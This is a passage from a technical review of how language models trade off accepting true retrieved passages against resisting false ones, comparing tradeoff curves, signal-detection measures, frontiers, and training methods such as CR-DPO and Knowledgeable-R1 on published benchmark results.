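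The curve is most useful for comparing models. Suppose model A accepts more true corrections than model B, but also more false ones. A may just accept passages more readily, in which case changing B's setting would give it the same scores as A. Or one model may be better at distinguishing true passages from false ones, and no change of setting would let the other match it. A pair of scores for each model often fits both explanations.

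### Drawing the curve

Huang and colleagues' internal-confidence thresholding makes such a curve easy to draw, because its threshold can be varied. The model answers each question once from memory and once from the passage. The system gives the answer from memory if the model's confidence in it is above the threshold, and otherwise gives the answer from the passage.

In an invented example, a model is asked ten questions. From memory, it gets six right, with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40, and four wrong, with confidences of 0.80, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. It always reads the passage correctly.

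| Threshold | True-context accuracy | False-context accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.35 | 80 | 60 |
| 0.55 | 90 | 50 |
| 0.82 | 100 | 30 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.55, the system keeps five correct answers from memory and one wrong one. It therefore misses one correction out of ten when the passages are true, and answers five questions correctly when the passages are false.

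In the first row, the model always ignores the passage, and in the last, it always follows it. If the model's confidence were unrelated to whether it was right, the points in between would fall on a straight line joining those two. The coin-tossing policy, which scores 80 with true passages and 30 with false ones, is the midpoint of that line. When the example model scores 80 with true passages, it scores 60 with false ones, which is 30 points above the line because of discrimination. No threshold reaches the perfect chooser's 100 and 60, because the model is more confident in one of its wrong memories (0.80) than in three of its right ones. The marathon record in August would be a wrong memory of this kind.

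Thresholds also take little compute to test, since the researcher can record the answers and confidences once and apply every threshold afterwards. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, give the standard procedure for classifiers, which is to sort the items by score and go down the list, updating the tallies. The resulting chart, called an ROC curve, plots the share of positive cases a classifier accepts against the share of negative cases it wrongly accepts. Other settings take more compute, because changing the prompt requires a new run on every question, and changing a weight used in training requires training a new model.

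### A setting tested only on false passages

*Parameters vs. Context* introduced a method, CK-PLUG, with a setting designed for this kind of control. Whenever the model is about to produce a word, the method compares two sets of probabilities for that word, one calculated with the passage in the prompt and one without it. If the passage has made the model less certain, the method treats this as a sign of conflict and scores each candidate word by:

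score = α × log p(without passage) + (1 − α) × log [p(with passage) / p(without passage)]

At α = 1, only memory counts, and at α = 0, only what the passage adds to memory does. At α = 0.5, the two memory terms cancel and leave half of log p(with passage), which ranks words in the same order as the unmodified model. As expected, results at 0.5 are close to the model's normal behaviour.

*Parameters vs. Context* (2025) tested the method on Natural Questions passages with false answers swapped in. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

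| Setting | Gives the passage's answer | Gives the remembered answer | Memorisation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 43.9% | 34.1% | 43.5% |
| α = 0 | 63.5% | 7.3% | 9.9% |
| α = 0.5 | 44.7% | 32.5% | 42.1% |
| α = 1 | 22.5% | 57.6% | 71.9% |

The ratio rises almost in a straight line, since halfway between 9.9% and 71.9% is 40.9%. That makes the setting predictable, but it isn't evidence of discrimination, because a system that ignored the passage at random with probability α and otherwise copied it would have a memorisation ratio of exactly α.

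Every passage in this test is false, so the results give only half of a tradeoff curve. The model gives its remembered answer about eight times as often at α = 1 as at α = 0, which is an improvement if the passages are misleading. But the test doesn't measure how many true corrections the model rejects at the same setting. Running the same values of α on the unedited passages would supply the other half of the curve.

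The paper tests CK-PLUG on ordinary retrieved documents, where Llama 3 8B's accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 45.2% to 46.5%. The method set α automatically from the model's certainty, so the result is a single operating point. The retrieved documents were also a mix of good and bad in unknown proportions.

A setting can also cause more answers to match neither the passage nor the model's memory. When the researchers removed the conflict check and applied the formula to every word, Llama 3 8B gave either the passage's answer or the remembered one in only 53.8% of its outputs at α = 0, down from 82.4% with the check. The memorisation ratio leaves out all other answers, so it would not show this drop. A curve should therefore plot accuracies, with the share of answers that match neither source reported alongside.

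### Measuring discrimination with one number

Most published tests report one operating point per model. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people notice faint signals, offers a way to estimate discrimination from that single point if we accept some assumptions. Imagine that each passage strikes the model as more or less credible, and that the model accepts every passage above some cutoff. The credibility of right passages follows one bell curve and that of false passages another. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and the criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to whether models act when they should, gives the formulas:

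d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Here H is the share of right passages the model accepts and F is the share of false passages it accepts. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A model that accepts both kinds of passage equally often has a d′ of zero. A negative c means the model leans towards accepting passages.

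In ClashEval, Claude Opus took the passage's answer 90.1% of the time when only the passage was right and 31.3% of the time when only the model's memory was right. The z-scores of these rates are 1.29 and −0.49, and the difference between them, d′, is about 1.8. GPT-4o's rates were 90.3% and 60.8%, with z-scores of 1.30 and 0.27, so its d′ is about 1.0. ClashEval doesn't use signal detection theory, so all the values below are calculated from its published rates. The last column leaves out answers that matched neither source.

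| Model | d′ | c | d′ without third answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 1.77 | −0.40 | 2.09 |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.43 | −0.46 | 1.65 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.11 | −0.53 | 1.26 |
| GPT-4o | 1.02 | −0.79 | 1.33 |
| Llama-3 | 0.74 | −0.44 | 1.08 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.68 | −0.66 | 0.93 |

Opus and GPT-4o accepted right passages equally often, but GPT-4o accepted more false ones. Making GPT-4o more sceptical would probably not be enough for it to match Opus. If its cutoff were strict enough that it accepted only 31.3% of false passages, as Opus does, the formulas predict that it would accept only about 70% of right ones. GPT-4o is both readier to accept passages than Opus and worse at telling right ones from false ones.

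The gap between those two models is much larger than the sampling error, which is about ±0.15 for each d′ if Wu and colleagues' published intervals are 95% intervals. The order of Llama-3 and GPT-3.5 is uncertain, and so is the order of GPT-4o and Gemini, which reverses depending on how we treat the third answers.

A bigger problem is that H and F, like the ClashEval rates they come from, are measured on different questions, so a positive d′ may only reflect the model relying more on passages about unfamiliar subjects. Opus's d′ of 1.8 therefore doesn't show that it would do better than chance on the marathon question, where its memory is the same in March and August.

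The formulas also assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this assumption for a related ability, how well three models' confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. The widths were unequal in all 42 conditions. When widths differ, a d′ calculated from one point depends partly on where the cutoff is, so d′ isn't strictly comparable between models with different values of c. Detecting the difference in width requires several points on a curve.

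Measuring the curve is better than calculating it, because the formulas may predict scores the model can't reach. GPT-4o accepted false passages 60.8% of the time. If Opus were made to accept them as often, the formulas with equal widths predict that it would accept 98% of right passages. But when only the passage was right, Opus gave a third answer 5.7% of the time, and a looser cutoff might not correct those mistakes. If they remained, Opus could accept at most 94.3% of right passages.

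### Settings that change more than readiness

A setting traces a clean tradeoff only if it changes the criterion but not discrimination. Temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, changed both when Cacioli ran 8,000 questions at seven temperatures on each of the three models, for 168,000 trials in all. As temperature rose from 0.1 to 2.0, the criterion shifted and discrimination, measured by the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), increased by 0.07 to 0.15.

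That increase didn't mean the models knew more. On TriviaQA, the base version of Llama 3 8B fell from 59.2% to 33.6% accuracy. Cacioli attributes the better separation to a wider spread of confidence values at high temperatures. Temperature also changes which answer a model gives, whereas the sound in a hearing test stays the same however willing the listener is to report it. Operating points measured at different temperatures may therefore lie on different curves.

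Other changes come closer to moving only the criterion. *Represented but misread* (2026) tried to shift language models' bias towards one response when they judged texts. In the 14 comparisons where no condition had reached a floor or ceiling, the criterion moved reliably in all 14 and d′ in only three. The average change in d′ was 0.10, about an eighth of the difference in d′ between Opus and GPT-4o in ClashEval. Across all 72 comparisons, however, d′ changed reliably in 28, so anyone drawing a curve should check whether d′ changed.

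### Frontiers and the convex hull

A Pareto frontier uses the same two scores as a tradeoff curve but joins operating points from different models or methods. A developer moves along a curve by adjusting one system and along a frontier by switching systems. The frontier also depends on which systems the researchers included, and adding a good one can remove several others from it.

Huang and colleagues report results for ten methods on GPT-4o mini, including closed-book answering, and five are on the frontier. The plain prompt, the warning prompt, explicit reasoning and closed-book answering are each best when true passages make up some share of the total. The fifth method, internal-confidence thresholding, scores 81.4 on true passages and 52.5 on false ones. Explicit reasoning scores higher on true passages (87.1) but slightly lower on false ones (51.9), so it doesn't beat thresholding on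 both.

Even so, thresholding is never the best choice for accuracy. A system that answered a random 15% of the questions closed-book and used explicit reasoning for the rest would score about 83 with true passages and 53 with false ones, beating thresholding on both.

The convex hull accounts for such mixtures. On a chart of the two scores, it is the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around all the points. The thresholding point falls just inside the band, on the side facing the perfect score. Provost and Fawcett prove a corresponding result for ROC charts, that some method on the hull does at least as well as any other, whatever the mix of cases and the weight given to each kind of error. They also show that a weighted coin toss between two neighbouring methods on the hull can reach any point on the edge joining them.

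A little geometry explains why a point inside the hull can't win. With true-context accuracy on the horizontal axis and false-context accuracy on the vertical one, all points with the same overall accuracy lie on a straight line with slope:

slope = −π / (1 − π)

The best method for a given π is the last point that a line of slope −π / (1 − π) touches as it slides outward. That point is a corner of the hull, unless two methods tie and the line touches the whole edge between them. The edge from explicit reasoning to the warning prompt drops 5.7 points while moving 4.6 to the right, a slope of −1.25. The two methods therefore tie when π / (1 − π) is 1.25, which makes π 55.5%. When a larger share of passages is true, the warning prompt does better than explicit reasoning.

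Being on the Pareto frontier can still matter when a developer has a fixed requirement. If accuracy with false passages must be at least 52%, explicit reasoning narrowly fails, and thresholding is the best single method that passes. A mixture would be better here too. Producing one answer in fifty closed-book and the rest with explicit reasoning gives 52.0% accuracy with false passages and 86.5% with true ones, which is five points more than thresholding gets with true passages. However, a user who asks the same question twice may get answers from two different methods.

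These results don't rule out thresholding, because 81.4 and 52.5 are its scores at only one threshold. Huang and colleagues note that the threshold can be fixed at 0.5 or tuned on separate data. Other thresholds would produce other points, and some might lie outside the current hull. Sweeping the threshold on the answers they had already collected would show whether any do.

Curves for two models can cross, so that one model is better when a developer wants high accuracy on true context and the other is better when resistance to misleading context matters more. Provost and Fawcett would call one model better in all cases only if its curve were above the other's at every point.

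### The frontiers in CUB

*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) contains the largest published frontier analysis in this area. It tests seven methods for changing how models use context, across 11 models. The methods include better prompts, fine-tuning, changes to decoding, and a "multi-agent" approach that uses separate model calls to check whether the passage is relevant and whether the answer follows it. Some methods don't work with every model, so the results cover 64 combinations of model and method, including each model with no method applied.

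The three datasets are CounterFact, with one-sentence facts such as where a band was formed, Natural Questions, and DRUID, where the model judges a claim against evidence from the web. CUB's two scores are:

faithfulness = average of the shares of matching answers on correct and on conflicting passages

robustness = share of unchanged answers on irrelevant passages

The first score counts an answer as matching if the passage supports it, even when the passage is false. The second counts an answer as unchanged if the model gave the same answer without a passage, whether or not that answer is right. A model that believed every relevant passage and ignored every irrelevant one would score 100 on both. It would also give Kipchoge's time in March, so its false-context accuracy would be zero. CUB therefore measures a real tradeoff, but a different one from the tradeoff between accepting corrections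 and resisting false claims.

The table lists every combination that Hagström and colleagues place on their frontiers. Its last column shows combinations from the benchmark's full results that score at least as well as the listed one on both axes and better on at least one.

| Dataset | On the published frontier | Faithfulness | Robustness | Beaten by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | Qwen 32B, prompting | 100.0 | 80.7 | None |
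| CounterFact | Pythia, prompting | 99.8 | 86.1 | None |
| CounterFact | Pythia, fine-tuning | 82.5 | 89.4 | GPT-4.1, prompting (97.8, 94.0) |
| CounterFact | Pythia, no method | 78.3 | 91.5 | GPT-4.1, prompting (97.8, 94.0) |
| CounterFact | Qwen 1.5B instruct, multi-agent | 61.6 | 99.9 | GPT-4.1, multi-agent (81.6, 100.0) |
| CounterFact | Qwen 32B instruct, multi-agent | 60.3 | 100.0 | GPT-4.1, multi-agent (81.6, 100.0) |
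| Natural Questions | Qwen 32B, fine-tuning | 74.2 | 46.3 | None |
| Natural Questions | Qwen 32B instruct, ACD (decoding) | 67.7 | 57.4 | None |
| Natural Questions | Qwen 32B, ACD (decoding) | 65.9 | 57.6 | None |
| Natural Questions | Qwen 7B instruct, multi-agent | 59.1 | 73.3 | GPT-4.1, multi-agent (63.9, 76.0) |
| DRUID | Qwen 32B instruct, multi-agent | 74.3 | 94.1 | None |
| DRUID | Qwen 1.5B, COIECD (decoding) | 46.3 | 100.0 | GPT-4.1 mini, multi-agent (72.3, 100.0) |

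Half of the twelve entries don't belong on a frontier that includes all 11 models, probably because the analysis left out the three models that Hagström and colleagues used through an online service: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Command A. Command A with prompting should also be on the DRUID frontier, with a faithfulness of 79.0 and a robustness of 70.6. Pythia's three appearances on CounterFact may partly reflect the choice of questions, because Hagström and colleagues built that dataset from facts that Pythia had memorised.

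CUB's results do allow a plot of the two abilities this subject is about, because Hagström and colleagues also report accuracy against the true answer. On Natural Questions, Qwen 32B instruct with ACD, a decoding method, got 80.1% right with correct passages and 35.3% with conflicting ones. Without any method, the same model scored 81.4% and 28.6%. GPT-4.1 scored 82.0% and 28.4% with the multi-agent method, and 84.2% and about 25% without it. These four are the frontier for true-context and false-context accuracy, and only the first is on CUB's published frontier for that dataset. Qwen 32B with fine-tuning, the most faithful entry there, scored only 79.2% and 20.3%. (The scoring is lenient, since it only checks whether the model's first word appears in the correct answer.)

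### How much of a frontier is luck?

Only about 17 of the 4,302 items in the DRUID test set (0.4%) have irrelevant passages, and the whole robustness axis depends on them. A score of 94.12% is 16 out of 17, one answer short of 100%, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 99%. Faithfulness on DRUID is measured on more than 4,000 items, so its margin of error is only about one point either way.

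Comparing many systems makes the problem worse, because a frontier picks out the highest scores, including those that are high by chance. If all 64 combinations had a true robustness of 90%, about 11 would get all 17 items right. Eight combinations in CUB have perfect robustness on DRUID, and we can't tell from the results which of them would keep it on a larger test.

Adding more items wouldn't correct errors in the labels. Hagström and colleagues found 244 Natural Questions items, 14% of those with passages labeled irrelevant, where at least five of nine models switched to the correct answer after reading the passage. Some of those passages probably contained the answer, and CUB would give a model a lower robustness score for reading them correctly.

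A frontier should therefore show an uncertainty region around each point. A researcher can estimate one by resampling the questions many times, keeping each question's true and false passages together, and recalculating both scores each time. Recording how often each method lands on the frontier or the hull is more informative than listing the winners from one sample. If the researcher uses a separate interval for each score instead, each needs about 97.5% coverage to give a 95% region for the pair, because two independent 95% intervals both contain the true values only about 90% of the time.

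Resampling might overturn, for example, the conclusion about GPT-4o mini's confidence thresholding, because the method's point lies less than one percentage point inside the hull. The published percentages are consistent with 300 questions in five of the six datasets and 176 in the other, which would give each average for false passages a margin of error of about two points.

d′ cannot be calculated directly from a perfect score, because z(100%) is infinite. Cacioli uses a standard correction that adds half an item to the number accepted and one to the total, so 17 out of 17 becomes 17.5 out of 18, or 97.2%. With small samples, this correction can noticeably change d′.

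### Choosing settings on separate data

Plotting every setting on the test questions is a fair way to describe a model, but reporting only the score of the best-looking setting is unfair, because that setting is likely to have done well on those questions partly by chance. The usual solution is to choose settings on one group of questions and report scores on another.

CUB does this with 198 development items per dataset. Hagström and colleagues use them to choose among 12 prompts and to set most of the methods' other options, generally picking the option with the highest average score over correct, conflicting and irrelevant passages. This avoids tuning on the test set, but each type of passage has only 66 development items, so a score near 50% could be off by 12 points either way. Sampling error may easily affect which of two similar prompts they choose.

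Tuning for one average also gives each method a single operating point, suited to an equal mix of the three passage types. A method with a good curve can miss the frontier because its chosen setting does not suit a particular use. Researchers could instead tune each method on the development questions for several values of π, from mostly false to mostly true passages, and run every chosen setting on the test questions. This would give each method a short curve, and the comparison would no longer depend on one assumption about how often the passages are right.

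## Do training and prompting improve both abilities, or trade one for the other?

A method that makes a model resist more false passages has improved the model only if the unmodified model could not have reached an equally good pair of scores more cheaply. The cheapest alternative is to switch at random. Suppose a system answers a share s of the questions from memory, without looking at the passage, and answers the rest with the plain prompt. If the plain prompt scores T with true passages and F with false ones, and closed-book accuracy is m, the system scores:

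true-context accuracy = (1 − s) × T + s × m

false-context accuracy = (1 − s) × F + s × m

As s goes from 0 to 1, these scores trace a straight line from the plain prompt to closed-book answering. A method that scores above this line makes the model better at telling true passages from false ones, while one on the line only makes it less ready to accept passages. For GPT-4o mini, the warning prompt is well above the line. In Huang and colleagues' averages, it scored 46.2 with false passages, whereas random switching with the same true-context accuracy would have scored 12.5.

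Training should have to meet a higher standard, because a developer can also adjust the unmodified model by changing its prompt or setting a threshold on its confidence. Training helps the developer only if the trained model beats the unmodified model with the best prompt or threshold.

### Keeping the more probable of two answers

Wu and colleagues tried a correction that needs no training. The model answers each question once without the passage and once with it, and the system keeps the answer whose words have the higher average probability. On the ClashEval items where exactly one source is right, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.3%.

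Comparing the probabilities directly favours the passage's answer, because answers given with a passage mostly had high probabilities, while answers from memory had probabilities spread almost evenly. A second version therefore compares percentiles. For example, an answer from memory with a probability of 0.70 might rank above 65% of the model's other answers from memory, while an answer from the passage with a probability of 0.95 might rank above only 40% of its other passage answers. The first version would keep the passage's answer, and the second would keep the remembered one. The table gives results for the second version, and its last column is 100% minus the sum of the other three.

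| Model | Accuracy | Context bias | Prior bias | Answers from neither source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, uncorrected | 61.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o, corrected | 75.4% | 10.7% | 8.5% | 5.4% |
| GPT-3.5, uncorrected | 53.9% | 31.3% | 2.8% | 12.0% |
| GPT-3.5, corrected | 70.1% | 11.0% | 14.7% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3, uncorrected | 50.0% | 26.4% | 2.1% | 21.5% |
| Llama-3, corrected | 64.9% | 11.1% | 18.8% | 5.2% |

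Prior bias rose for every model, so the correction does trade one ability for the other. To test whether it does more than that, Wu and colleagues compared it with random switching. They replaced GPT-4o's answers with its remembered ones at random until prior bias reached 8.5%, the same as with the correction. Accuracy was 57.5%, compared with 75.4% for the correction. The published rates imply a figure nearer 60% for random switching, but that is still far lower. Random switching reduces accuracy here because always answering from memory scores exactly 50% on these items.

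Making GPT-4o more sceptical by other means would probably not have worked as well either. These reported biases are half the actual rates, so the corrected GPT-4o adopted about 21% of false passages, down from 61%. The signal-detection formulas predict that an unmodified GPT-4o with a cutoff that strict would accept about 59% of right passages. The corrected system accepted between 72% and 83%, depending on how the answers from neither source were distributed. It was therefore better at telling right passages from false ones, although it accepted fewer right passages than the uncorrected model, which accepted 90%.

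Llama-3's accuracy rose for a different reason. Answers found in neither source almost disappeared, because a system that falls back on the remembered answer can't produce a third one. Context bias fell by 15.3 points and prior bias rose by 16.7, so the two changes roughly cancelled out. Llama-3's d′ was 0.74 before the correction and between about 0.8 and 1.1 after it.

Huang and colleagues ran the same two versions on Llama-3-8B and got the opposite result on questions from ClashEval. Switching from probabilities to percentiles lowered the average of true-context and false-context accuracy from 47.1 to 39.4, while the plain prompt scored 49.4. ClashEval's accuracy weights the two kinds of conflict equally, as if the model knew half of the answers. In Huang and colleagues' sample the model knew only 19.3% of them, so in their test it had very little to gain from resisting false context and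 a lot to lose from rejecting corrections.

The percentile version was still about five points above the random-switching line on those questions. A method can therefore choose between sources better than chance and still do worse than no method at all, if it moves the model to a part of the curve that doesn't suit the test. Huang and colleagues also object to the percentile rule itself, because when a model knows a subject very well, even one of its less confident answers from memory may be more reliable than a passage answer with a top percentile.

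### Warnings, written reasoning and preference training

Huang and colleagues' warning prompt adds a warning and also moves the passage from before the question to after it. In their pilot experiments, this order made the model rely more on memory, so the wording alone may have had a smaller effect than the scores suggest.

In explicit reasoning, the model writes out the facts behind its own answer and checks the passage against them before choosing between the two. This works well for GPT-4o mini but poorly for Llama-3-8B. When asked which city had Richard Daley as mayor for 21 years, Llama stated that he was mayor of Chicago from 1955 to 1976, but then followed a passage naming Philadelphia because the passage gave specific details.

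Huang and colleagues trained Llama to reason better with a method they call CR-DPO. It uses direct preference optimisation, which takes pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. The pairs come from the model itself:

- If the remembered answer is wrong, they give the model a correct passage, tell it truthfully which answer is right and ask it to explain why. That explanation is the preferred response.
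- They then give it the same material but claim that the remembered answer is right. The explanation it writes for this false claim is the rejected response.
- If the remembered answer is right, they repeat the process with the roles reversed.

Training on these data therefore rewards both accepting and resisting the context, whereas Bi and colleagues' training on ConFiQA-style passages always rewarded following the passage. The next table gives averages over the six datasets. Its last column, calculated from the published scores, is the false-context accuracy that random switching would reach at the same true-context accuracy.

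| Llama-3-8B with | True-context accuracy | False-context accuracy | Random switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 91.8 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Warning prompt | 86.4 | 25.0 | 14.8 |
| Explicit reasoning | 79.5 | 27.5 | 20.5 |
| Tuned confidence threshold | 81.8 | 39.4 | 18.6 |
| CR-DPO | 82.5 | 42.3 | 18.0 |

CR-DPO scores higher than explicit reasoning on both measures, by 3 points with true passages and 15 with false ones. Huang and colleagues base their reported 8.9-point improvement on this comparison. But when the passage is true, CR-DPO is 9 points less accurate than just adding the passage to the prompt, so it doesn't improve both abilities over the most common way of using the model.

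Internal-confidence thresholding with a tuned cutoff is a more demanding comparison because it doesn't change the model's weights. CR-DPO scores only 0.6 points higher with true passages and 3 points higher with false ones, and sampling error could account for much of that lead. Apparently, most of what CR-DPO achieves is possible without training, by using the model's existing confidence.

CR-DPO does have a practical advantage, because Huang and colleagues tuned the threshold separately for each dataset, using questions with a half-and-half mix of true and false passages. A developer may not have such questions. Their trained model also had to handle two datasets that were absent from its training:

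| Llama-3-8B with | FreshQA, true | FreshQA, false | ClashEval, true | ClashEval, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 91.3 | 2.7 | 88.0 | 10.7 |
| Tuned confidence threshold | 84.0 | 18.0 | 74.0 | 19.0 |
| CR-DPO | 70.0 | 29.3 | 86.3 | 13.3 |

On ClashEval, CR-DPO hardly changed the model's behaviour. On FreshQA, the model gained 27 points when given false passages and lost 21 when given true ones. People need retrieval most for questions whose answers change, as some of FreshQA's do, so the loss may matter more in practice than the gain.

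Huang and colleagues' training worked less well without written reasoning. When they trained the model to give only the final answer, its overall score fell by 7.5 points on average. Training on explanations written by GPT-4o also gave worse results on most datasets than training on Llama's own. GPT-4o's explanations rely on facts that Llama may not know, so imitating them could teach Llama to claim knowledge it lacks.

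### Rewarding answers from memory

Reinforcement learning has the model produce many answers, scores them and makes the successful ones more likely. When a passage is in the prompt, nearly all the answers that the model produces follow it. The model then seldom produces an answer from memory that training could reward. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) introduced a method, Knowledgeable-R1, that puts such answers into the training directly. It combines three policies, which are three ways of pairing a prompt with an answer:

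| Policy | Prompt | Answer | What training encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric | Question only | From memory | Accurate memory |
| Context-aware | Question and passage | Produced with the passage | Good use of the passage |
| Robust parametric | Question and passage | The one already given from memory | Keeping a right memory despite the passage |

The robust policy reuses the answer that the model gave to the question alone, rather than generating a new one. It calculates how probable that answer is once the passage is in the prompt, and raises the probability if the answer earned a good reward.

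Whether a reward counts as good depends on what the method compares it with:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

For the parametric policy, the group is the other answers from memory. For the robust policy, it is a pool of all answers to the prompt with the passage, including the context-aware ones. The context-aware policy adds two advantages, one from its own group and one from the pool. This is meant to make the model favour the passage when both sources are right.

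In the pool, answers from memory are usually worse than answers from the passage, so ordinary training would soon teach the model to stop using memory. The method therefore multiplies every negative advantage of the robust policy by a factor β between 0.01 and 1, which is recalculated during training and falls when passages are doing better than memory. On the ConFiQA questions whose passages contain several false facts, β reached its minimum of 0.01 within eight training steps. After that, a wrong answer from memory received 1% of the normal penalty, while a right one earned the full reward. Average accuracy on that set was 56.4% with the adjustable β, 56.0% with β fixed at 0.01, and 48.1% with β fixed at 1. The gain therefore comes mainly from reducing the penalty for wrong answers from memory, and adjusting β during training adds little.

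The paper's abstract claims large gains with false passages "without degradation when the retrieved context is fully accurate". Compared with plain prompting, the claim holds in all 12 published comparisons on ConFiQA (four models on three sets of questions). But plain prompting involves no training. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data, known as GRPO, is the closer comparison. These are the results for questions that take several steps:

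| Model | Correct passage, ordinary | Correct passage, Knowledgeable-R1 | False passage, ordinary | False passage, Knowledgeable-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 71.0% | 66.2% | 19.9% | 28.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.6% | 75.1% | 26.9% | 43.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1% | 73.8% | 41.6% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.6% | 70.6% | 38.9% | 47.8% |

Knowledgeable-R1 is less accurate than ordinary reinforcement learning with correct passages for all four models here, and in 9 of the 12 comparisons overall. The largest loss is 10.8 points, for the smallest model on passages with several changed facts. Knowledgeable-R1 is more accurate with false passages in all 12 comparisons. On average, it loses 2.4 points with correct passages and gains 8.3 with false ones, so ordinary reinforcement learning would be more accurate overall if more than about 77% of passages were correct.

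In an appendix, the authors acknowledge the gap for Qwen2.5-7B and vary the weights on the three policies to close it. The weights are in the order parametric, context-aware, robust:

| Weights | Correct passage | False passage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 (default) | 75.5% | 37.3% |
| 1 : 2 : 1 | 78.0% | 32.7% |
| 0 : 1 : 1 | 75.7% | 35.5% |
| 0 : 1 : 0 (ordinary reinforcement learning) | 77.4% | 19.7% |

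When the context-aware policy is given double weight, Knowledgeable-R1 beats ordinary reinforcement learning on both scores. The percentages are consistent with a set of 592 questions with correct passages, so the lead there would be only four questions, but the 13-point lead with false passages is far beyond sampling error. This is better evidence than the paper's headline results that training can lift the trade-off curve, because resistance improves with no measurable loss on correct passages. The sweep covered only one model and one set of questions, and the paper's default remained the more cautious 1 : 1 : 1 weighting.

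### Can a model learn to recognise edited passages?

Training Qwen2.5-7B with Knowledgeable-R1 produced results that wouldn't be expected if the model simply chose between its memory and the passage. On the multi-step questions, the trained model answered 36.7% correctly with no passage and 43.9% with a false one. On the questions whose passages contain several changed facts, it was right 22.6% of the time when its memory and the passage had both been wrong, compared with 10.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

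Some of the possible sources are harmless. A false passage about a multi-step question may state some of the steps correctly and leave the model to recall only one fact. The authors also used the model's closed-book answers from before training to classify what it remembered, and training raised its recall on the multi-step questions from 25.9% to 36.7%.

The passages may also contain cues that they are false. An edited ConFiQA passage that calls Bobby Moore an American might still describe him captaining England, and a model could learn that such mismatches are a sign of a false passage without knowing where he was born. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* reports checking whether a context was correct by "looking for made-up sources". The paper doesn't explain the phrase, but if false passages cite sources that don't exist, the model could learn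 the same check. Training and test passages come from the same benchmark, so a high test score wouldn't distinguish this skill from weighing a claim against memory. Zhang and colleagues' model learned a similar shortcut. It told two datasets apart and failed when they swapped roles.

An experiment with different training mixtures gives some further evidence. The authors trained Qwen2.5-7B on multi-step questions with false passages making up 1%, 25% or 50% of the data:

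| False passages in training | Method | Correct passage | False passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Ordinary | 73.6% | 14.3% |
| 1% | Knowledgeable-R1 | 72.1% | 17.3% |
| 25% | Ordinary | 74.9% | 20.0% |
| 25% | Knowledgeable-R1 | 73.8% | 29.3% |
| 50% | Ordinary | 77.6% | 26.9% |
| 50% | Knowledgeable-R1 | 75.1% | 43.9% |

They conclude from the 1% rows that the method learns "a genuine decision boundary" and doesn't simply absorb how often passages are wrong. In those rows, its advantage with false passages is 3 points, or 18 questions if the set has 594, as the percentages suggest. With correct passages, it gets nine fewer questions right out of about 606. Its score of 17.3% with false passages is also well below the 25.9% that the untrained model scores by ignoring those passages altogether. The method needs many false passages in training to produce its large gains.

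As the share of false passages in training grew, accuracy rose with both false and correct passages, for both methods. If training had only made the models less likely to rely on any passage, accuracy with correct passages would have fallen. The extra false examples must have helped them tell the two kinds apart. The models may have learned to judge whether a passage is true or only to recognise edited text, and these results fit either explanation.

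Testing on false passages from a different source would help separate these explanations. The paper also tests the method on irrelevant and partly relevant documents, but those don't contain a false answer. Huang and colleagues' results on ClashEval are closer to such a test, because another team edited those passages in its own way. CR-DPO raised resistance there by less than 3 points, but the model knew few of the answers, so the largest possible gain was less than 9 points.

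### Training on arguments that may be right or wrong

As with retrieved passages, a model has to judge which of a conversation partner's claims to accept, and researchers have trained models both to accept good claims and to resist bad ones. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B debate trivia questions. At each turn, a model wrote several replies under different instructions, such as to be agreeable or to be stubborn, and each reply started its own branch of the conversation. A reply earned a point if its answer was right, plus the points of all the replies that followed from it. Their method, persuasion-balanced training (PBT), teaches the model to prefer the higher-scoring of two alternative replies. Examples of resistance were more common, so they discarded some to train equally on resisting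 and accepting persuasion.

For comparison, they also trained some models only on examples of resisting and others only on examples of accepting. In half of the test conversations, the model has given a right answer and the other speaker argues for a wrong one. In the other half, the model has given a wrong answer and the other speaker argues for the right one. Each cell below is the share of right answers the model kept plus the share of wrong answers it corrected.

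| Model | Untrained | Accept-only | Resist-only | PBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.3 + 65.6 = 90.9 | 20.9 + 62.6 = 83.5 | 64.7 + 22.4 = 87.1 | 53.0 + 59.2 = 112.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1 + 59.2 = 86.3 | 27.6 + 57.4 = 85.0 | 54.7 + 19.4 = 74.1 | 61.7 + 60.2 = 121.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.5 + 61.5 = 116.0 | 41.7 + 66.2 = 107.9 | 50.7 + 13.7 = 64.4 | 80.4 + 68.7 = 149.1 |

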